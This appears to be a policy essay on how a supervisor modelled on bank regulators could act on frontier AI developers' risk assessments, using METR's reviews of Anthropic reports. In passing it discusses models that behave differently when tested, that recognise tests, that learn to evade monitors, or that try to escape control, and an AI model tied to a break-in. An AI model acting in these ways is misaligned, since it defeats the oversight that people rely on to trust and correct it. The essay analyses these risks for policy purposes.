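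A supervisor could choose any percentage within a tier, much as the ECB picks a figure within the range for a score. The second tier ends at 10% and the third starts at 20%, so moving from the second to the third at least doubles the reserve.

Unlike new equity, money that a developer has to keep in cash can't buy chips, though investors may simply supply more.

However, revenue is a poor measure of danger. The internal OpenAI model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in had no paying customers, so its reserve would have been zero. A free model with open weights would need no reserve either.

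A more basic objection, from a commenter on the proposal, was that regulators make banks hold capital because banks pose direct financial risks, whereas people who worry about misaligned AI mainly fear extinction and the loss of livelihoods. The proposal's author agreed that those harms matter more, but replied that money is tangible, policymakers can control it, and it is probably their only way to put pressure on developers. He expected a larger reserve to reduce a developer's forecast earnings, and therefore its market value, until the developer made its models safer.

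The reply goes too far in calling money the only way to put pressure on a developer, since a supervisor could also restrict a release or order better safeguards. The reply is right that owners notice costs, but the reserve may cost them too little to change much. Trout doubts that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion, in case of a major accident. This is partly because leaders of AI companies seem to believe that the race to build human-level AI will decide humanity's future. Trout works for an AI insurance company and is only guessing about two people, but the guess is plausible.

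### Losses larger than the firm

Even owners who care only about money have little reason to worry about a loss they could never pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident as costing $30,000, because a court can't collect more. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof.

Suppose a developer could pay at most $60 billion, and each year its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected loss is only $60 million. A safeguard that halved the risk for $200 million a year would cut the expected harm by $500 million a year but save the developer only $30 million, so owners who looked only at their own losses wouldn't buy it.

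A $20 billion bond would hardly change this. If the developer funded the bond from its existing $60 billion, it would have no more to lose than before. If new investors supplied the money, the developer would have $80 billion to lose, and the safeguard would save it $40 million a year, still far less than the safeguard would cost. The bond would matter more if the developer might otherwise move its money out of a court's reach. Boyd describes firms that shelter assets overseas or sell off their assets before their obligations fall due.

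Trout judges that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could easily pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers might cover for one firm. Smaller start-ups probably couldn't, and OpenAI and Anthropic could only if investors were willing to rescue them. These judgements date from 2025, and the leading developers have grown since. But no developer could pay for a disaster costing many trillions of dollars.

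Compulsory insurance can deter carelessness more than a reserve can, if the insurer can see how careful its customer is. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, that person's expected loss is $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000. A precaution that reduces the chance of harm from 1% to 0.9% then saves $500 in premiums, whereas without insurance it would reduce the person's expected loss by only $100.

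If an insurer can't observe precautions, it charges careful and careless customers the same premium. Insurance then weakens the incentive to be careful, and Shavell finds that a minimum-asset rule may work better. An AI developer's insurer could observe some precautions, such as security controls and hours of outside testing, but it would have the same trouble as a supervisor in assessing a model that behaves differently in tests than in deployment.

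### Charging for a disaster in advance

Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a hypothetical case in which a company's AI system kills a million people. Compensation would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance, so the company would have no financial reason to care about any harm beyond that point.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants courts to charge developers for such risks when a smaller accident reveals them. Suppose a developer released a model in a way that created a 1 in 100 chance of an ordinary accident and a one in a million chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is $1 million. To make the developer bear that cost in advance, a court would need to add $100 million in punitive damages if the ordinary accident happened.

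Weil would allow this only to the extent that the cheapest ways to prevent the small accident also make the disaster less likely. He concedes that developers might respond by eliminating the small accidents, which serve as warnings, while doing little to prevent the disaster. Cristian Trout adds in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that courts would have to guess at the probabilities, and that a developer might find good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety research.

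A supervisor couldn't use punitive damages anyway, because only courts award them. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his argument, Weil also calls for strict liability, under which victims wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless. And he wants developers to carry insurance that scales with their models' dangerous capabilities, according to *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Harvard Law School's announcement of a talk he gave in February. A supervisor could adapt the insurance requirement by demanding, say, $2 billion of cover instead of $1 billion from a developer whose risk assessment fell short.

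Trout proposes instead that the government insure the disasters that private insurers can't. Developers whose models take more than a certain amount of computing power to train would pay a fee for every training run. If experts estimated a 1 in 100,000 chance that a run would lead to a $1 trillion disaster, for example, the fee would be $10 million.

The experts would include the developers, who know most about their models but have a reason to understate the risk. Trout would therefore ignore a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee. To reward honesty, all respondents would earn more for answers that were more common than the group had predicted. The government would spend the fees partly on safety research, giving the largest top-ups to projects that several developers had chosen to support.

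The fee is graduated, and a supervisor could raise it for a poor risk assessment. But Trout notes that governments are judgment-proof against existential risks too, so for those risks the scheme would in effect be a tax that pays for research.

### How nuclear operators share the bill

The closest precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs who pays for accidents at American nuclear plants. According to Trout and colleagues, ordinary insurance covers about the first $500 million. Nuclear operators together cover about the next $13 billion, and the government takes responsibility for losses beyond that. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes the operators' own liability as capped at the most insurance the industry can get.

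Operators pay into the shared layer only after an accident, wherever it happens, so each has a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. Because the United States has more than 90 reactors, operators owe at most about $140 million for each one. If five AI developers shared a layer of the same size, each would owe up to $2.6 billion. They would have a strong reason to watch one another, but some might be unable to pay after an AI disaster had made investors nervous about the whole industry.

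Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that AI law should follow the nuclear example by making it clear who is liable and requiring that party to insure. He expects insurers to study the risks and push for safer designs, but not to replace regulation.

The government's fees under the Act depended on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could reduce its fee by building a smaller plant but not by running it more safely. Trout recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, adjusted for better training methods. That fee could also fail to reward safety unless the experts considered each developer's safeguards as well.

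*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-supported compensation may leave the public with the losses while the companies keep the profits. In the nuclear scheme, however, the industry pays first, and the government has so far collected slightly more than it has spent. The American terrorism insurance scheme is more of a subsidy, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that it has encouraged carelessness.

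### What insurers would cover in 2026

A supervisor that ordered a developer to buy $2 billion of insurance might find that nobody would sell it. Most insurance for AI accidents has been "silent", meaning it comes from ordinary business policies that don't mention AI. Insurers have started to remove it. In January 2026, new standard wording took effect that lets American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which cover claims for injury and damage. Trout and colleagues report that several large insurers have filed their own exclusions, and that state regulators have approved over 80% of such forms.

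A few insurers now sell policies specifically for AI, covering failures such as invented answers and leaked data. The highest limit is about $50 million, less than 0.1% of the $67.9 billion a year that Anterola and colleagues estimated for cyberattacks using an openly available model as capable as Mythos Preview.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists conditions that make a risk insurable, including that losses happen by chance and have a limited maximum size, and that customers can afford the premium. Losses from an AI-assisted epidemic have no obvious maximum, and an attacker would cause them on purpose. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also supply more than 80% of the models businesses use, so a fault in one could produce thousands of claims at once. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by the underlying model, but those are the losses a supervisor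 of AI developers most wants covered.

They, many of whom work in insurance, think AI insurance policies could reach limits in the billions by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data and standards. For catastrophes, they suggest that developers form a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers) and sell catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster occurs.

Such bonds might also create an outside market that continuously reprices a developer's risk, which Mehta found AI lacks. If investors demanded a higher return from one developer than from another, the supervisor would have an early warning. But investors know much less than developers do, and someone would still have to assess the risk before investors could price it. Catastrophe bonds are also expensive, because investors put up all the money in advance. They provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover.

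### Money on the five tests

Bonds, reserves and required insurance are all *graduated*, since a supervisor can set any amount. In practice, though, an order to buy more cover than insurers will sell amounts to a ban, and the insurers rather than the supervisor decide when it ends.

They are also *measurable*. Anyone with access to the account can confirm a deposit, and the limit of an insurance policy is written in the contract. A reserve on the developer's own books needs more checking, because the developer might hold it in assets such as shares in other AI companies, which could lose their value in the same disaster. Keeping the reserve in safe assets in an independent trust would solve most of that problem.

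Bonds and reserves are easily *reversible* because the supervisor can return the money in a day, and the developer loses only what it could have earned on it. An insurance premium can't be recovered, although a safer developer should pay less the following year.

Money is general in one sense, because the same $5 billion could compensate victims of fraud, a cyberattack or a faulty medical tool. A supervisor could therefore demand it without knowing which part of a risk assessment was wrong. Of the measures discussed so far, only money shares this property with bank capital, and insurance lacks it if the policy contains exclusions.

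A bond or cash reserve gives people only weak protection. It works best as compensation after the harm, for victims whose losses are financial and smaller than the fund. It can prevent harm only by changing what the developer does. The daily cost of a bond gives owners a reason to fix a fault quickly, and a good insurer might insist on better controls. Unless the developer fixes the fault or improves its controls, the model stays as dangerous as it was, so a supervisor that required a bond would still have to restrict the model or require stronger safeguards in the meantime.

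## Who could order such a measure, and how would the decision be made?

On 20 October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a review of part of Anthropic's latest risk report. The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but they didn't think the report established this. A bank supervisor with the same opinion of a bank's self-assessment could raise the bank's capital requirement, whereas METR could only publish its opinion.

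### What METR examined and found

In its August report, which covered February to July, Anthropic raised its risk rating for "misalignment in high-stakes settings" from very low to low (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

Anthropic built its misalignment argument from eight main claims, much like a safety case. One claim is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. Four weaker arguments support it, based on experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, how the company trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" if they don't share a weakness, but they may well share one. If models can recognise tests, both the earlier models' record and the current models'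 test results could look better than they should.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

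The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but did neither. The reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments.

Anthropic had no obligation to respond. In November it delayed training its next model, partly to improve alignment, but it chose this measure itself and decided how long the delay would last.

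Outside criticism can still improve a self-assessment. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February report on whether AI could automate research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR objected to the survey's sample size and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had only the report's evidence, but it accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared later. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report as they had discussed.

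METR therefore twice accepted Anthropic's rating but rejected the reasoning behind it. Bank supervisors know this kind of fault well. The ECB would count poor stress tests against a bank even if the bank had enough capital.

METR disagreed with Anthropic a little more in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. When a developer and an outside reviewer disagree about a threshold, the developer decides unless the law gives the decision to someone else.

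### What the law already allows

Three laws come closest to giving somebody else that decision.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | 2 August 2026 for general-purpose models | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Enforcer | European Commission, through its AI Office | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a new office in the state's financial regulator |
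| Can order safeguards | Yes | No | No |
| Can restrict or withdraw a model | Yes | No | No |
| Largest fine | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. If these aren't enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model and appoint independent experts to help. Under Article 93, it can ask the developer to add safeguards, restrict the model or take it off the market. Article 101 lets it fine developers, including for withholding information, refusing access to the model or ignoring a measure it has requested.

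Developers' duties under the Act began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Models already on the market in August 2025 must comply by August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, but it did not propose delaying the start of these enforcement powers.

The AI Office is also told about some incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI told the office about the July break-in at Hugging Face, and contrasts this with assessments that American state laws may be poorly equipped to handle such incidents.

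California can fine a large developer that doesn't publish its safety framework, breaks that framework, fails to report a serious incident or makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An honest but unconvincing risk assessment isn't on that list, so METR's criticism alone would probably not justify a fine. A $1 million fine would also be small for a company like OpenAI, equal to about 40 minutes of revenue at the $13 billion a year it projected for 2025. A fine of three per cent of that annual revenue would be $390 million.

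New York's law is similar, but it places its AI office inside the department that supervises the state's banks and insurers. The AI office's staff will have colleagues whose job is to review firms' self-assessments, but they won't share those colleagues' power to act on what they find.

The US government has no general law of this kind. It got Fable 5 withdrawn in June, but only through export controls. In September the White House preferred a voluntary accord. Six companies signed it, agreeing to terms on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating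 ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". But the administration was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

### Proposals for an American supervisor

Anthropic published its own plan in June. Developers would issue a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. The Decoder explains that a rating and assignment system would stop companies from picking the most lenient evaluator. Under the plan, the government could fine developers for false statements and block risky models. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the plan goes beyond California and New York law mainly by requiring regular risk reports and independent evaluators.

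Whether a regulator can stop a release depends on its legal powers and on what happens if it misses a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed federal framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government agency, would have to evaluate each advanced model before release. CAISI couldn't block the model, and the developer could release it anyway if the agency missed its deadline. If the agency had too few staff to finish on time, developers could release models without a completed evaluation.

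Amodei's November plan calls for mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and rules to pace frontier AI development as a whole. The government could also block risky training.

Terry (2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that Anthropic wants rules that would hurt its rivals more than itself. Karpf (2026) had raised a related worry about Amodei's September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He thinks the industry needs rules, but that a company winning the race and preparing to sell its shares to the public shouldn't set the pace.

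The waiting period doesn't fit Sacks's charge well, because it would most burden whichever company had just trained the strongest model, and Anthropic is a likely candidate. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Risk reports and embedded evaluators fit the charge better, because a large company can afford them more easily than a new one.

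A draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked in October, and it gives critics a stronger argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that the bill would have overridden so much state law that it wasn't clearly better than no bill. In June, Anthropic had said Congress should override state law only with a federal regime at least as strict. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, objected that the bill seemed to set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better.

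Another model is FINRA, the private organisation that American stockbrokers have to join. It writes rules for its members, inspects them and can fine or expel them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA and can overturn its decisions. An AI version could charge its members enough to pay expert salaries, and it could change its rules faster than Congress can pass a law. FINRA has around 3,000 member firms, so no one firm can expect to control it, but the Institute for Security and Technology counts only roughly five frontier developers. Those five would fund the body that judged them, and expelling one would remove about a fifth of its members.

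Wills proposes a closer copy of bank supervision in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*. He would forbid companies to train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power unless they submit to a supervisor. He defines supervision as wide powers to gather information, combined with discretion to act on it. The supervisor could read internal documents, interview staff and observe meetings. At first it might only spread good practices from one developer to another. If it found a serious risk, it could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

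Wills argues that discretion suits AI supervision because fixed rules would be out of date within months. The supervisor can begin with informal advice and increase the pressure only if a developer ignores it, which gives developers a reason to be open. He also lists many drawbacks. Supervisors may defer to firms that could offer them much higher salaries. They may act arbitrarily or too harshly, and developers may not know in advance what will satisfy them. Thieves might target the supervisor to steal the information it holds.

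### METR's findings as a supervisor's decision

If a supervisor with powers like the ECB's had reached METR's conclusions itself in October, it might have decided as follows. The scores, amounts and deadlines are invented.

| Step | Possible decision | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The report doesn't confidently rule out serious misalignment | Law outside the EU: a right to look behind the developer's report |
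| Score | 2 for the level of risk, 3 for controls, 3 overall | Measurement: agreed indicators for either score |
| Lever | Wider monitoring of internal AI agents, and a cap on their number until it is running | Law: a power to act on weak evidence without showing danger |
| Size | Monitor 95% of the agents' work instead of 60%; cap their number at today's level | Measurement: a link between the score and the amount |
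| Deadline | Before staff start using the next, more capable model | Law: clear authority over models used only inside the company |
| Release condition | Monitors catch 90% of the misbehaviour that outside testers plant | Measurement: proof that planted examples resemble real ones |
| Appeal | Ten days to reply, then a ruling by an independent panel within a month | Law: a procedure this quick |

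Of the steps in this decision, finding a risk assessment inadequate has the most support in existing practice. METR reached such a finding from one document. A supervisor with the EU's powers could also demand the evidence behind that document and test the model.

The ECB scores the level of a risk separately from the controls on it, which suits METR's findings rather well. METR thought the level of risk was low because the models had limited abilities, but it had doubts about the controls. An AI supervisor would have reason to give controls even more weight than the ECB does, because a developer's next model is meant to be more capable, while a bank's mortgage portfolio doesn't usually become much riskier in a few months.

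The ECB starts from standard indicators, though, and an AI supervisor would have none. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control. Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. She also notes that companies don't make standard claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. As a result, two competent supervisors might give the same report different scores, such as a 2 and a 4.

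The choice of measure depends on where the danger is. Anthropic considers a misaligned model less likely to cause catastrophic harm when used outside the company than when used inside it, so misuse filters and delaying public release would do little about this shortfall. Wider monitoring would address it directly, and a cap on the number of agents would limit the danger while Anthropic extended the monitoring.

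The legal obstacles to such a measure are greater than the technical ones. The EU can require safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has given rise to serious and well-supported concern about that risk. A supervisor would struggle to meet that condition if it thought that the risk was probably low but that the evidence for this was poor. APRA faced no such obstacle in 2019, when it raised the capital requirements of three financially sound banks because they managed their risks badly. A law modelled on Pillar 2 would have to let the supervisor act when a developer has failed to show that a risk is acceptable, even if nobody has shown that it is unacceptable.

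The AI Act applies to models that a developer places on the EU market. A model used only by the developer's own staff may fall outside it, depending on what they use it for. The Act may therefore not cover the most likely source of harm in Anthropic's analysis.

No formula converts a control score of 3 into a requirement to monitor 95% of the agents' work. The supervisor could publish a range for each score in advance, so that developers knew what to expect. Banks accept quite wide ranges. With the same six scores, supervisors could have set the invented bank's add-on anywhere from 100 to 240 basis points, or €1 billion to €2.4 billion, before any final adjustment. Even if they chose the wrong figure within that range, the extra capital would still give depositors some protection. But extra monitoring may achieve nothing if the model has learned to evade the monitor.

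The order should set a condition for lifting it that the developer can meet. A requirement to "rule out misalignment" would fail this test because people haven't agreed on what evidence would be enough. In May, METR made requests that were easier to check, asking for a larger survey sample, more detailed answer options, and a correct count of the replies. The order could similarly require monitors to catch a given share of planted misbehaviour, though a developer could train its monitors on the sort of examples it expects the testers to plant.

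### A yearly cycle and a ten-week cycle

The timetable for setting banks' capital requirements would be too slow for AI. Most of the figures behind the ECB's requirements for 2026 will be two years old by the last day those requirements apply.

METR's evaluations of Anthropic's strongest models suggest how quickly new models arrive. METR (2026) published its evaluation of Mythos 5 on 9 June. Its evaluation of Mythos 5.1 followed 12 weeks later, and its evaluation of Mythos 5.2 about ten weeks after that. At this rate, four or five models would arrive during one bank cycle.

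METR's October review was much faster than a bank review but still late, appearing about three months after the date to which Anthropic's claim applied. By then METR had already evaluated Mythos 5.1 and, on 23 September, recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 (METR, 2026).

Evaluators can work faster by examining less. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model, along with scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff. For Mythos 5, it tried to find the limit of the model's abilities quickly by using 38 of its hardest software tasks, but the tasks weren't hard enough to reveal it. METR relied partly on other information from Anthropic to judge that the model was in line with the earlier trend.

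A supervisor could avoid some of this problem by attaching its orders to the developer rather than to a model. A bank's capital add-on stays in force whatever new loans the bank makes. Likewise, an order to monitor 95% of internal agents' work could apply to Mythos 5.1 and every later model until the supervisor was satisfied with the developer's controls. The supervisor would review the order whenever the developer had a significantly stronger model or an incident, rather than on fixed dates.

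Appeals would also need to be faster than they are for banks, because a developer that wins after two years can't recover its lead. A bank that disagrees with the ECB can reply to the draft decision, ask an internal board to review the final one, and then go to the EU's courts. It normally has to meet the requirement in the meantime, but if it wins two years later, it can pay the extra capital out to its shareholders and has lost fairly little.

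The right to reply is worth keeping even if it takes time. The operator's analysis persuaded the NRC to lower its rating for the damaged reactor in Arkansas. Under the AI Act, the Commission similarly has to send developers its preliminary findings and hear their answer before fining them, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Extra monitoring could begin at once, even while an appeal is pending, because it does little lasting damage to a developer. An order for a long delay could wait for the panel's ruling unless the danger was immediate.

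### How much discretion to allow

Bank supervisors use a lot of judgement, but within limits that favour caution. Suppose the ECB's indicators give a bank a 2. Under the limits that Bobeică and Oprică describe, one team may improve the score to a 1 and another may worsen it to a 4. But both teams start from the same score, so a reviewer can ask either one to explain why its final score differs.

An AI supervisor would need such limits more than a bank supervisor does, but would have less to base them on. The ECB can compare a bank with more than a hundred others and notice if one supervisory team is unusually harsh. With five developers, an AI supervisor would have almost no average to compare against, and a rule written for "developers with weak internal monitoring" might apply to only one company. This makes it harder to tell a justified decision from favouritism or a grudge.

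There is a real danger that a government would use this power to punish a developer over a dispute unrelated to the quality of its risk assessment. Early in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on using its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued the government. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei counts the company's part in the dispute among the choices that hurt it most. If the government could delay a developer's next model for 90 days, it would have a strong means of pressure in the next such dispute, and it could describe the delay as a safety measure.

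An abusive capital add-on is a smaller threat than an abusive order to stop a model, since a profitable bank can usually afford the extra capital. A sensible law would therefore give an AI supervisor more freedom with mild measures than with severe ones. The supervisor might be able to order more testing or monitoring on its own, but need a court's agreement to stop a model for longer than, say, a month. Making the supervisor independent of ministers, as the ECB is, would also help prevent abuse.

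The opposite danger is a supervisor that is too friendly to developers. The staff who understand a developer's models best could often earn several times as much by joining the developer. Wills suggests that a government can attract some of them with the chance to serve the public and make decisions that matter. That probably works for some people, but they may stay only a few years, and those who hope to work for a developer next have a reason to go easy on it.

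Publishing the reasons for each decision would make both kinds of abuse easier to detect. AI developers have a fair argument against full disclosure, since details of their research could help rivals build more capable models. But withholding those details can remove much of the evidence from a published report. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this, and it listed what it could and couldn't discuss.

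Bank supervisors also keep much of their evidence secret, but the ECB publishes most banks' capital add-ons, so outsiders can see how strictly it treats each of those banks. If an AI supervisor's order covers internal monitoring that must be kept secret, the public can check neither the evidence nor the order. The developer's main protection would be an appeal panel with access to the secret evidence. Another body, perhaps a legislative committee, would have to review that evidence on the public's behalf.

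### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have begun to give outsiders access before any law requires it. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto what they publish. These terms are clearly better than those of the misalignment review, whose reviewers took on the work before Anthropic announced the new arrangement.

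OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Having four evaluators makes it less likely that they all miss the same fault. But each may see only part of the company, and a fault could fall in a gap between their scopes.

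Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such close ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

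METR's record is evidence against the concern about capture. Its staff twice told Anthropic that its evidence was inadequate, and in November they suggested that the company had missed its own warning threshold. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to have published that. The concern about authority is harder to answer. In Wills's terms, embedded evaluators have much of a supervisor's access to information but none of its discretion to act. A bank examiner who finds a serious fault can report it to colleagues who can issue an order, while METR's staff can report it to Anthropic and, after any redactions, to the public.

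Publicity puts some pressure on a developer, especially one that presents itself as careful and is about to sell shares. It works less well on a company whose customers and investors don't mind, and a regulator can't control how much pressure it applies.

Financial regulation shows how private evaluators can work under public authority. Britain's regulators can require a bank to pay for an examination by an outside expert, and can choose the expert. The expert investigates and reports, and the regulator decides what to do. The AI Office's power to appoint independent experts could support a similar arrangement in Europe. In the United States, Anthropic's June proposal to assign evaluators to developers would remove one source of evaluators' dependence on developers. METR's staff could then do much the same work as they do now, but Anthropic could no longer end their access.
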